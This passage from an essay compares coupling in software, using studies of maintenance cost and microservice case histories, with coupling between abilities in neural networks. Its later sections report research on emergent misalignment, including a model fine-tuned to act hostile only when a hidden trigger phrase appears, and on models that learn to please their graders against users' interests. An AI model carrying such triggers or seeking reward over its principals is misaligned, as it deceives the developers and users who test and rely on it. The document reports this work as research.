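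| Update | Peripheral files surviving | Core files surviving | Surviving peripheral files with surprise links | Surviving core files with surprise links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second release | 42% | 80% | 19% | 94% |
| Second to third | 28% | 69% | 16% | 93% |
| Third to fourth | 85% | 97% | 4% | 75% |
| Fourth to fifth | 61% | 90% | 10% | 87% |
| Fifth to sixth | 94% | 99% | 2% | 52% |

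These figures are predictions from a statistical model fitted to all the releases together. The surprise-link figures for peripheral files in the first two rows are not very reliable, because only three such files survived the first update and only one survived the second. The later rows are based on hundreds of files.

MacCormack and colleagues conclude that tightly coupled files are "harder to kill" and harder to maintain. An obvious alternative is that core files survive because they are important. They reply that designers ought to replace important files more often, to take advantage of technical advances. I doubt—

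though the data cannot settle it—that this reply is enough, since a file that many others rely on may also last because it works well. The surprise links are better evidence of upkeep, but the model doesn't account for a file's size or for how much work programmers did on it, and a large, busy file has more chances to acquire a new link.

The same data complicate the second law of software evolution. Of 6,495 surprise changes to dependencies, 3,915 removed a dependency and 2,580 added one, so on balance maintenance reduced coupling in the old part of this program.

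### Defects, output and departures

Sturtevant accounted for size and activity directly. He used 94,364 observations of files from eight releases by a firm he calls Iron Bridge Software, and sorted the files using the method of MacCormack and colleagues. His regression predicts how many lines programmers changed in a file to fix bugs, controlling for the file's length and age, the amount of other work on it, the release, and the number of separate paths through its most complicated function.

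For an average file with simple functions, the model predicts these amounts of repair:

| Position of the file | Lines changed to fix bugs, per release |
|---|---|
| Peripheral | 2.2 |
| Utility (many files depend on it, but it depends on few) | 3.2 |
| Control (it depends on many files, but few depend on it) | 5.2 |
| Core | 7.0 |

Sturtevant summarises the gap between the first and last rows as 3.1 times as many bugs, although the figure is strictly for lines of repair. Core files whose functions were also very complicated needed 18.4 lines of repair, 8.3 times as many as simple peripheral files. The middle rows suggest that depending on many files causes more trouble than having many dependents. That would make sense if utility files have stable interfaces and are unlikely to break when something else changes.

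The evidence on productivity is weaker. Sturtevant followed 178 developers over the eight releases, compared each developer's output at different times, and estimated that moving from peripheral to core files halved the new code a developer produced. The result is only just statistically significant. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, because a careful ten-line change to a core file may be worth more than a hundred lines elsewhere.

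He also analysed staff turnover among 108 people. The predicted chance of leaving the firm within eight years, whether by resignation or dismissal, rose from 5 per cent for the developers who did the smallest share of their work in core files to 44 per cent for those who did the largest. Because the analysis compares different people, the increase could reflect whom managers assigned to the core as much as the effect of working there.

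Sturtevant's doctoral thesis, *System design and the cost of architectural complexity* (2013), suggests that firms could estimate how much money a redesign would save by putting a monetary value on such differences. The estimate would be valid only if the architecture caused the differences. Some functions are inherently difficult, and that difficulty could make a file both central and prone to bugs. In that case, a redesign would move the difficult code without making it any easier.

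A few older studies did measure costs. Banker and colleagues (1993), as described by MacCormack and colleagues, studied 65 maintenance projects on 17 systems and found that projects cost more when the system was more complex. One of their two measures of complexity counted jumps to distant parts of the code, which are a kind of coupling. Barry and colleagues (2006) followed 23 applications over 20 years and found that greater use of standard components was associated with fewer and smaller later modifications.

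### Comparisons across many projects

Studies of one or two firms can't show whether the pattern is general. In *Decoupling Level* (2016), Mo, Cai and colleagues calculated propagation cost for 129 projects and found that it depends on the number of files. Among open-source projects with more than 1,000 files, 70 per cent had a propagation cost below 20 per cent, compared with about 48 per cent of smaller ones.

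In the commercial product in the 2007 study, propagation cost fell from 62 per cent to 6 per cent between the second and sixth releases, mostly because the developers added peripheral files. This enlarged the table without making the core any easier to work on. The average file was still connected to about 165 files, compared with 176 before.

Propagation cost can also fail to reflect problems that developers notice. The architects of one commercial project told Mo and colleagues that they had knowingly taken shortcuts for three years and that the program had become harder to maintain. Its propagation cost fell slightly over the same period, from 11 to 8 per cent. Mo and colleagues propose a different measure, based on how much of a program consists of small modules that developers can replace independently, and this measure did reflect the decline in maintainability.

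Even so, propagation cost correlated with all six of their indicators of difficult maintenance across 41 projects, with coefficients between 0.53 and 0.68. The indicators come from records of changes, because data on hours worked are, in their words, "virtually impossible to obtain". One indicator divides the total number of file changes by the number of distinct files changed. If three programmers change different files, the result is 1, and if all three change the same files, it is 3. This is the average number of times each file changed, so a popular project with a long history will score badly even if it is easy to maintain. The projects ranged from 346 recorded changes to more than 74,000, and the correlations don't adjust for this difference.

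Hansen, Jonasson and Neukirchen (2011) conducted the broadest of these studies, with the least clear result. *An Empirical Study of Software Architectures' Effect on Product Quality* covers 1,141 open-source Java projects. To account for project size, they first estimated how many links between packages (groups of related code) a project of a given size usually has. They then measured how far each project's number of links was above or below that estimate on a logarithmic scale, and compared this "coupling excess" with the share of reported defects that remained open.

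Among all the projects the relationship was weak. Among the 282 most mature, it was a curve:

open share = 0.22 − 0.095*x* + 0.60*x*²

where *x* is the coupling excess. The lowest share, about 22 per cent, occurs at *x* = 0.08, very close to ordinary coupling. It rises to about 28 per cent for a heavily coupled project (*x* = 0.4) and to about 35 per cent for a very loosely coupled one (*x* = −0.4). Loosely coupled projects also tended to have fewer downloads.

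This is fairly weak evidence against the view that less coupling is always better. The share of defects still open depends on how quickly volunteers close reports as well as on how hard the repairs are, and a project with few users may have nobody to close them. Hansen and colleagues' fullest models explained between 1.5 and 13 per cent of the variation in their measures of quality, and they warn that some unknown factor might affect both quality and architecture. Still, their result is consistent with the objection that every division creates an interface somebody must maintain.

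### Premise 2 and learned weights

For ordinary software, the evidence supports a modest version of premise 2. Within a large program, the most tightly coupled files tend to need more repair, and at Iron Bridge this remained true after controlling for file size and the amount of other work on the files. The threefold difference comes from one firm and may not be typical. The association is less certain across projects, and these studies do not show that a team should keep dividing a program until its coupling is as low as possible.

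These findings apply fairly directly to the code around an AI model, such as the programs that manage its searches, tools and records. They are much harder to apply to the model's weights, which have no files or declared dependencies. An engineer could treat each unit of a neural network as a file. In a simple network of 50 layers, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, each unit can affect itself and every unit in later layers, so the propagation cost is about 49 per cent. Training does not change this figure, because it alters the strengths of the connections but not their layout. The propagation cost would therefore be the same whether the network's abilities were separate or mixed together.

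One of Wang and colleagues' two mixtures of experts was much more modular than the other because of how the team had trained it. A map of the connections would not reveal this difference.

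## Case histories: software that was split up and software that was joined again

Statistical studies compare files and projects that differ in many ways. When a company splits a working program or joins one back together, it deliberately changes the coupling of a single product, so the product's history can show the effect of the change more directly. But companies usually write these histories themselves, and they rarely publicise a reorganisation they regret.

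Most of the histories concern microservices, which are small programs that each do one job, run separately and communicate over a network. A team can release a new version of one microservice without releasing the others.

### Amazon's bookstore

In 1998 Amazon's website ran on one large application and a set of shared databases. Every development team worked on that application and had to coordinate each release with all the other teams, according to *Modern applications at AWS* (2019), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels.

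Amazon's engineers described the problem in an internal document, *The Distributed Computing Manifesto*, which Vogels published on All Things Distributed in 2022. The company's programs read the databases directly, so whenever someone rearranged the data, other people had to rewrite programs whose functions had not changed. Parnas had described the same fault in his index program 26 years before the engineers wrote the document. The engineers proposed that programs reach the data only through services with defined interfaces. Amazon adopted the plan and also reorganised its developers into small teams, each responsible for a product, service or set of features.

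Vogels reports that Amazon went from dozens of feature releases a year to millions. But the company also grew enormously and automated its testing and releases, so it is unknown how much the split contributed. The count also overstates the benefit of microservices, because a team can raise it by dividing one release into ten smaller ones without doing any more work.

The engineers foresaw some of the problems. If a customer changed credit cards while an order was in progress, a central database needed only one correction. Once orders carried their own copies of the data between services, someone had to design a way for the correction to reach the order. The engineers warned that this made a correct initial design "much more important than in a monolithic system".

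Netflix also split up its software, after a corrupted database stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days in 2008. Over seven years it replaced one application with hundreds of microservices, and it reports better availability and a much lower cost per video started. But it moved from its own data centres to Amazon's cloud at the same time, and it credits the cloud with most of these gains.

### Segment's move in both directions

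Segment, now part of Twilio, collects data about what people do on websites and in apps, and forwards it to more than a hundred outside services, such as Google Analytics, which it calls destinations. Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018) explains both why the company split its program and why it joined the parts again.

Segment at first put all the data in one queue. When a destination stopped responding, its data went back into the queue for another attempt and delayed deliveries to every other destination. Segment solved the problem by giving each destination its own queue and its own service. It later moved the code for each service into a separate repository, because a single broken test had held up changes to all of them.

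The services still had some tasks in common, and this caused new problems. Each service had to work out a user's name, for example, from data that might label it "name", "first_name" or "firstName". Segment put the code for such tasks in shared libraries. Improving a library meant testing and releasing dozens of services, so engineers who were short of time updated the library only in the service they were working on. Eventually the services were all using different versions of the libraries. By the time there were more than 140 services, three full-time engineers were spending most of their time just keeping the system running.

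Segment merged the services into one and chose a single version of each of the 120 outside packages they used. Before it could do this, it had to repair its tests, which sent real requests to the destinations and could fail because a password had expired. Engineers recorded the destinations' replies and played them back during testing, which cut the time for the full set of tests from as much as an hour to milliseconds.

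Segment made 32 improvements to its shared libraries under the old design and, a year later, 46 under the new one. This is modest evidence, since the count doesn't measure the size of the improvements and the better tests probably account for some of the increase. The company also accepted that a bug in the code for one destination can now crash the service for all of them.

Simon's theory leaves open what to do when many parts need the same thing, and Segment ran into this problem. Its separate services worked well for handling the differences between destinations, but poorly for what the destinations had in common. Specialised AI models could have the same problem, since they all need to understand ordinary language.

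### Prime Video's monitoring tool

The most famous reversal, which was smaller than its reputation suggests, involved one Amazon Prime Video tool that checked streams for faults in picture and sound. Its engineers had built it from many small components that Amazon's cloud ran on demand. One cloud service directed the sequence of steps, and another stored video frames as they passed between components. Marcin Kolny, one of the engineers, explained in a post quoted by The Stack that this design could handle only about 5 per cent of the expected load. The team put the components into a single process, and infrastructure costs fell by over 90 per cent, as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Prime Video Sparks Serverless Debate by Switching to Monolith* (2023).

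This case concerned one tool, but many commentators took it as a verdict on microservices in general. Adrian Cockcroft, a former Amazon executive who had also worked on Netflix's cloud design, described the result as a single long-running microservice rather than a monolith, and said it reused most of the existing code. The saving was in running costs, so the case is only indirect evidence about maintenance.

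In *Monoliths are not dinosaurs* (All Things Distributed, 2023), Vogels replied that combining services is worth trying if they always contribute to the same response, have the same scaling, performance and security needs, and belong to one team. His counter-example is Amazon's storage service S3, which grew from a few microservices in 2006 to more than 300. The conditions seem sensible but too strict. Segment's destinations had very different loads, yet the company found that mixing them in one service made sudden surges easier to absorb.

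### How common reversals are

Su, Li and Taibi (2024), in *From Microservice to Monolith*, searched for every documented return to a monolith and found four: Segment, Prime Video's tool, the design company InVision, and the control software of Istio, a system for managing network traffic between services. Cost was a reason in all four. Istio's case is perhaps the most instructive, because its developers took on the extra work of keeping components separately releasable but always released them together.

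The evidence is thin. Only one of the 295 academic papers that Su and colleagues screened qualified, so they relied mainly on 31 blog posts and articles. They blame microservices for Segment's blocked queue, but Segment says that splitting its software fixed the queue. They also say that their sources reported only benefits after returning to a monolith, although Segment listed three drawbacks. Microservices remain common. In a 2025 survey, CNCF, an industry foundation for cloud software, found that 46 per cent of server-side developers use them.

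A more systematic record comes from Carbon Health, an American company that runs medical clinics. It started moving features into microservices in 2021. *Incidents During Microservice Decomposition* (Eldenk and Çetin, 2025) classifies 107 incidents there, most of which affected all users. Counting an incident once for each category it fell into, the yearly totals were 39 in 2021, 74 in 2022, when most of the splitting took place, 28 in 2023 and 17 in 2024. Faults caused by moving or reorganising code rose from none in 2021 to 13 in 2022.

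Splitting the program seems to have made things worse at first and better later, but other things changed too. The company had about 10 developers in 2020, 100 at its peak in 2022 and 30 by 2025, and fewer developers make fewer changes that can go wrong. Most features also stayed in the original program, which still holds about three-quarters of the database tables. Eldenk and Çetin, who work at the company, think the biggest help came from dividing that program internally, with each subject in its own package and its workings hidden behind an interface. Their data can't separate this from the other causes, but if they are right, a company may be able to get much of the benefit of modules while still running one program.

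### Two questions inside the word "monolithic"

People use "monolithic" to mean either that a program runs as one unit or that its source code is badly divided. A famous argument about operating systems shows why the difference matters.

In January 1992 Andrew Tanenbaum, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, posted a message titled "LINUX is obsolete" to an online discussion group. Tanenbaum had written MINIX, a small operating system for teaching. MINIX had a microkernel design. Its kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, did very little, and separate programs managed files and memory by exchanging messages. Linux, which the Finnish student Linus Torvalds had released a few months earlier, did all this work inside one large kernel. Tanenbaum called that "a giant step back into the 1970s". Torvalds agreed that microkernels were nicer in theory, but pointed out that Linux was available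 and worked, and that MINIX had flaws too, such as a file system that could handle only one request at a time.

Tanenbaum predicted that within five years everyone would be running GNU, a free system whose planned kernel was a microkernel. Instead, Linux spread to most of the world's servers and, through Android, to most smartphones. Its price, licence and timing helped, so its success does not prove that large kernels are better. Tanenbaum's concern about reliability also remains, because a faulty driver (the code that operates a particular device) can still crash the whole Linux kernel.

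Linux shows that a program that runs as one unit can stay maintainable for decades if its source code is well divided. File systems and drivers connect to the rest of the kernel through common interfaces, so a programmer can usually add one without changing the others. MacCormack and colleagues found Linux less tightly coupled than the first version of Mozilla. Linux developers do change those internal interfaces, but because the code is all in one place, whoever makes the change can update everything that uses it, which Segment's engineers couldn't easily do across 140 repositories.

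Shopify, which provides software for online shops, chose a modular monolith, a single program whose code is divided into parts with clear boundaries. *Deconstructing the Monolith* (2019), by Kirsten Westeinde, then an engineer there, explains why. More than a thousand developers had worked on the company's main program over more than a decade, and changes had begun to have surprising effects. For example, if the code for shipping rates called the code for taxes, a change to taxes could alter shipping rates. Shopify considered microservices but decided to keep one program and one release process. It regrouped the code by business subject, such as orders or billing, and built tools to detect code that crossed the boundaries.

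Fagbola (2026), in *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform*, comes closest to separating the two questions by experiment. One company's banking software runs either as nine services or as three larger programs, both built from the same source code in the same separate repositories. Fagbola ran the two versions side by side in a simulation of Amazon's cloud, and they produced identical outcomes in 47 tests of financial operations. The three-program version handled 2.3 times as many read requests and cut the estimated cost of computing for the services by 11 to 24 per cent, but a crash in its main program stops five modules at once.

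Joining the modules also created a few new couplings. The modules must all use the same version of any outside library, and one module's settings can overwrite another's. In the worst case, a module that failed to state which bank a request came from would have run without the filter that keeps each bank's data separate, and no error would have appeared. Fagbola found this by running the program and added a check at start-up. When he then deliberately introduced 16 faults, such built-in checks caught 10, tests of the software's behaviour caught 5 more, and one went unnoticed.

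| System | How it runs | How its source is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's site in 1998 | One application with shared databases | Poorly, with programs tied to the layout of the data |
| Segment before the merger | More than 140 services | Into separate repositories, with diverging versions of shared code |
| Linux | One kernel | Into parts with common interfaces |
| Shopify | One application | By business subject, with automated boundary checks |
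| Fagbola's banking platform | Nine services or three programs | Into the same separate repositories in both versions |

Running a program's parts separately mainly limits how far a crash can spread and lets teams release at different times. Dividing the source mainly reduces how much code a programmer must understand and edit to make a change. A neural network's weights run as one unit, as Linux does, but they are harder to maintain because they have no readable source that developers could divide.

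### Therac-25 and independent checks

The Therac-25 radiation machine often appears in arguments against monolithic systems. Its designers had removed independent safety switches and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In some of them, an operator had typed the wrong treatment mode and corrected it within about eight seconds. The software could miss the correction and leave parts of the machine set for different treatments.

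The Therac-20, an earlier model, had the same software fault. When its operators made the same quick corrections, the machine's independent switches blew a fuse and no patient received an overdose. Accident histories rarely offer a comparison this close to a controlled one, and it suggests that the later model's lack of these switches allowed the overdoses.

One person wrote the program, and it ran on a computer with very little memory, so its size was not the problem. Coupling contributed, because several tasks ran at once and shared the same stored values, but dividing the software more cleanly would not have replaced a safeguard that worked when the software was wrong. Leveson and Turner also blamed poor testing, overconfidence in software and the manufacturer's slow response to reports of injuries. Engineers can add an independent check to a general AI model or to a group of specialised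 ones, and either design is dangerous without that check when a mistake could kill someone.

### Whether AI has made maintenance cheap

Changing a large program became less expensive in 2026, which weakens an assumption behind all these histories. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) that moving about 535,000 lines of it to the programming language Rust took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed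 a year or two.

Both accounts come from people with an interest in the result, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot. But even if the true savings were several times smaller, they would matter to the argument about coupling. Belady and Lehman's first law is that people keep changing a program until it is cheaper to replace it. If replacement costs far less, people will replace programs sooner, and the decay of a program's structure will do less harm.

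However, a program that is rewritten quickly may not be easier to maintain. A faithful translation can carry the old couplings into the new language, and these figures cover only the rewriting, not the years of upkeep afterwards.

Such a rewrite also depends on a reliable way to tell whether the new program behaves like the old one. Bun had a large set of tests, written mostly in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, that check what the finished program does. They don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same tests could be used on both versions. Where the tests leave a question open, engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results, as Fagbola did. Rust's compiler, which turns the source code into a runnable program, also rejects many mistakes in how the code handles memory. Without such checks, an AI system could still produce half a million lines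 in 11 days, but people would need far longer to find out whether the code was correct.

Cheap AI labour does not clearly favour large programs over small ones. It makes a tangled program easier to replace, but it could also have updated Segment's shared libraries in 140 repositories, a chore its engineers kept putting off. Good tests help both with replacing a program and with updating libraries across many repositories.

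For a model's weights, the nearest equivalents to a rewrite and a test suite are training a replacement and running a collection of evaluations. Many of Bun's tests have one right answer, but an evaluation may not, because people may disagree about matters such as how blunt a chatbot should be. When a test of ordinary code fails, an engineer or an AI agent can usually find the lines responsible and correct them. A failed evaluation seldom shows which weights to change, so the usual remedy is more training, which risks causing regressions.

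Distillation is closer to a translation, because the old model's answers serve as the reference for the new one. But it covers only the questions somebody thought to ask. So with AI, changing the code around a model takes far less work than it used to, but AI has helped much less with changing the weights.

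## Experiments on changing one ability in a shared network

Premise 3 is that a general model's abilities are tightly coupled. Under the basic mathematics of training, changing one ability can harm or help the others, and experiments have found both effects.

### Why shared weights couple abilities

A model's loss on a task is a number that measures its error. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. Let *a* be the gradient for task A and *b* the gradient for task B. A step of size *h* on task A changes the weights by −*ha*, so the two losses change by about

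change in A's loss = −*h* (*a* · *a*)

change in B's loss = −*h* (*a* · *b*)

where the dot product *a* · *b* multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results.

In a network with two weights, the gradients for tasks A and B might be *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−0.6, 0.8), with a step size of *h* = 0.1. Then *a* · *a* = 1, so a training step on A lowers A's loss by 0.10. But *a* · *b* = −0.6, so the same step raises B's loss by 0.06. If *b* were (0.6, 0.8) instead, *a* · *b* would be 0.6 and the step would lower B's loss by 0.06. If the two tasks used separate weights, each gradient would be zero wherever the other was not, so their dot product would be zero and training on A would not change B's loss.

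The formula holds only for small steps, and real training takes thousands of them, with the gradients changing along the way. It also doesn't give the size of the interference. Tasks do interfere, presumably because they rely on some of the same internal features and because small effects accumulate. Tasks with unrelated gradients would hardly affect each other, since two random directions in a space of a billion weights are almost perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.00003).

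### Catastrophic forgetting, from sums to language models

In a classic 1989 experiment, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involved the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on 17 sums that involved the number two. After one round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly.

Large language models can fail in the same way. Red Hat's *OSFT explained* (2026) describes a model whose score on a set of school maths problems fell from 29 per cent to 2 per cent after researchers fine-tuned it on eight other tasks in a row. Red Hat offers a tool to prevent this. The model was from the LLaMA‑2 family, which dates from 2023, but a more recent case is just as severe.

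Goedel-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its developers fine-tuned a general model, Qwen3‑32B, on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics and then applied reinforcement learning. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, found that the prover had almost entirely lost the ability to use tools, meaning to call other programs. On a standard test of this ability, the original model scored 89.4 per cent, while the prover scored close to zero even when explicitly told to use tools.

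The team then fine-tuned the prover on 100 examples in which a model searches a library of theorems while writing a proof. Its score on the general test rose to 83.8 per cent, although none of the examples resembled that test. 100 Lean proofs could hardly have taught tool use from nothing, so the earlier training had apparently suppressed the prover's ability to use tools without erasing it. The prover also solved 48 of the 186 problems in one Lean test, up from 40, because it could now look up theorems. On a second Lean test, it solved 200 of the 244 problems, down from 205.

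The repair took more work than the figure of 100 examples suggests. No existing model could produce suitable examples, because Qwen3 searched well but wrote proofs that almost never passed Lean's checks, while the prover didn't search. The team therefore had Qwen3 do the searching and the prover write the final proof. They obtained 18,000 usable examples from about 250,000 problems, chose 100 especially good ones, and trained on those for 128 passes.

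They also tried the simpler repair of blending the prover's weights with those of Qwen3 in various proportions. As the share of Qwen3 rose, tool use recovered but skill at Lean declined, and no blend was good at both.

### Whether separating weights prevents interference

In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four models that can both answer questions about images and generate new ones. The models differ in how much they share weights between these two tasks. The researchers taught each model to draw 19 particular subjects, one after another, from six to ten pictures of each. They then measured how much worse the model had become at understanding images.

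| Model | What image understanding and generation share | Average loss in understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Everything | 3.6 points |
| OmniDiffusion | The same main network, with a different way of generating images | 2.4 points |
| Janus-Pro | The main network, but not the components that read images in | Almost none |
| BAGEL | Attention layers, but with separate weights for each job | None |

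Training on understanding tasks could also interfere with drawing. After training on seven such tasks, the quality score for Chameleon's drawings of its subjects fell by 16.5 points, while BAGEL's barely fell.

BAGEL's result was guaranteed, because the training changed only weights that the model uses for generation. Janus-Pro's result is more informative, because its training changed about as many weights as Chameleon's, all in the shared network, yet did almost no damage. Sharing weights therefore makes interference possible but not inevitable. The four models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from sharing weights.

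Separating understanding from generation also did little to protect one subject from another. After BAGEL had learned all 19 subjects, its quality score for the first had dropped from 0.81 to 0.09, and the other models did about as badly. The researchers had trained all the subjects into one small set of added weights, so each new subject could overwrite the earlier ones. Separating the two abilities does not stop this, because the overwriting happens within one of them.

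The models' general ability to draw hardly changed. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that what a model learns after pre-training is what it forgets first. In Janus-Pro, a task that training had improved by 1.6 points later lost 0.1 points, while one that it had improved by 45.8 points lost 17.3. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a small gain leaves less to lose. But if the conclusion is right, refusals and other conduct that developers add late in training would also be among the first things a model forgets. That would fit the finding in *RefusalGuard* that harmless medical fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals.

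### Updates that did little harm

The experiments described so far trained models on narrow material that was unlike their earlier training data. Developers who only want to bring a model up to date can use much broader data. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training six models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages collected after each model's original data ended. They tested the models on questions about the news and on thirteen standard reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

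Five of the six models improved on questions about recent events, and five improved on questions about events before their original cut-off. No model's average over the thirteen benchmarks changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest single drop was 0.06 on a common-sense test, in the model family that had learned the most news.

A stable average can hide many individual changes, however, and Öncel and colleagues checked for this by following each question. On true-or-false questions about older events, OLMo2‑7B corrected its answers to 26.0 per cent of the questions and spoiled its answers to 9.3 per cent. Over 191 combinations of models and training settings, the pattern was roughly

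answers lost = 0.60 × answers gained + 2.5 percentage points

An update that gains 20 points would therefore lose 14.5, for a net gain of 5.5, and one that gains less than about 6 points would lose more than it gained. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since guessing on a true-or-false question gives the right answer about half the time. A customer who relied on one of those answers would still count its loss as a regression, even if the average rose.

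The mild overall result depends on the overlap between the new data and the old. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the web addresses in the new collections were new. The rest had also appeared in earlier collections, so the training repeated a good deal of old material. Öncel and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since anyone who updates a model from the web will get the same overlap. However, they tested only one update, and losses could build up over a series.

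Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, used a specialised subject. They trained eight Qwen models, of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on about 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, and then merged each one with its original version by blending the two sets of weights. On a group of general tests in German, every merged model matched or beat the average of the model it came from. The maths scores show how much of this was due to the merging:

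| Model | Original maths score | After medical training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

Before merging, seven of the eight models had become worse at maths. After merging, only two were still below their original scores.

It is unclear why blending worked here and failed for Goedel-Prover. Fine-tuning may have changed the prover's weights more, or blending may harm formal proof ability more than medical knowledge. The medical gains were also modest, so there was less improvement to lose.

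General tests can miss other kinds of damage. Doll and colleagues also tested their models on 180 conversations about health, scored against criteria written by doctors. Four of the eight models scored lower than their original versions, even though they had just been trained in this field. Most of the conversations were machine translations and the scores were noisy, so this is weak evidence of harm. The team didn't test refusals, which are among the things a hospital would most want to know about.

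### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on language and robot tasks. When both methods taught a new task equally well, reinforcement learning usually did less damage to old abilities. Forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original answers. Reinforcement learning tends to keep that distance small because it strengthens solutions the model already sometimes produces.

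This explanation suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm. In a small test problem, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed correct answers that were as close as possible to what the model already tended to produce. Fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

The Goedel-Prover results are consistent with this, though they don't test it directly. Reinforcement learning had raised the prover's score on the second Lean test from 205 problems to 214, and fine-tuning that version on the 100 tool-use examples lowered it to 203. But reinforcement learning on Lean hadn't restored tool use, and a method that stays close to the current model will also leave its gaps in place.

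### Narrow training that changed conduct broadly

Narrow training can also give a model new behaviour that nobody intended. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues trained GPT‑4o on insecure code, and it became hostile in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In another test, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. The fine-tuned model then behaved normally elsewhere, so the main experiment had spread something closer to a willingness to harm the user, not the habit of writing bad code. In a further test, the model wrote insecure code and gave hostile answers to unrelated questions only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. A developer who didn't know the phrase could test the model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

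OpenAI researchers proposed a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, bad examples in one subject strengthen a character that the model can adopt in any subject. In terms of the gradient formula, this would mean that the gradient for harmful code has a positive dot product with the gradient for harmful answers to other questions. The coupling also made the fault easier to repair, since a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed most of it.

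It is unclear how often ordinary training does this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's internal activity even on unrelated text, and that the shift reveals what the training data were about. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the shift. So experiments that use only narrow data, as most work on emergent misalignment does, may exaggerate the effects of the mixed training that developers normally use.

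Good conduct can spread as well. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which reinforcement learning rewarded traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic situations. In the open model GPT‑OSS‑20B, 100 training steps improved these traits in subjects left out of the training and made the model harder to talk into playing a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in other models, perhaps because they already behaved well or because the synthetic training data weren't good enough for them. If such training becomes reliable, a developer could improve a general model's conduct in every subject at once, whereas the owner of ten separate models might have to train each one.

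### How reinforcement learning spreads traits

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In a simple form,

change in the average trait = *h* × covariance of the trait with reward

where *h* is the strength of the training step. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and that long answers earn an average reward of 0.7 while short ones earn 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.05, so with *h* = 1 the share of long answers rises from 50 to 55 per cent in one step. Length may have nothing to do with why those answers earned more. They may simply have contained more careful reasoning. But if the model never gives a long answer, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread.

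The researchers first tested this prediction in an artificial model where they could set the correlation between trait and reward. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, as the equation predicts.

A general model trains in many environments, such as coding problems, office tasks and games, and this affects which traits training strengthens. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring these effects. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that earn reward in many environments. For example, if a developer runs 1,000 training steps in one environment, a trick that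 works only there gets 1,000 chances of reward. If the developer spreads those steps evenly over 100 environments, the trick gets only 10 chances. A strategy that works in every environment gets 1,000 chances in either case.

Checking one's work is a strategy of this kind, and so is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and supplying it. *Physics of RL* finds, in a mathematical toy model, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Variety could thus make a general model both more capable and more inclined to please its grader, while narrow training might leave a specialist with narrower bad habits. This would favour specialised parts, but the argument so far rests mostly on theory.

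Experiments with real models have had different results. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader later in a training run than it had earlier, when the grader's wishes conflicted with those of users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. That was one person's project during a course, and the two models' training differed in many ways, so it is weak evidence about why the results differ. It does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

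### Editing and removing single facts

A developer could correct facts one at a time if they occupied known places in the weights. Meng and colleagues (2022) came close to showing this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They traced simple facts to the middle layers of a network and changed them with a small, calculated adjustment to one layer. After one such edit, the model wrote as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. This counts against Boiten's view that a network has no internal structure related to what it does.

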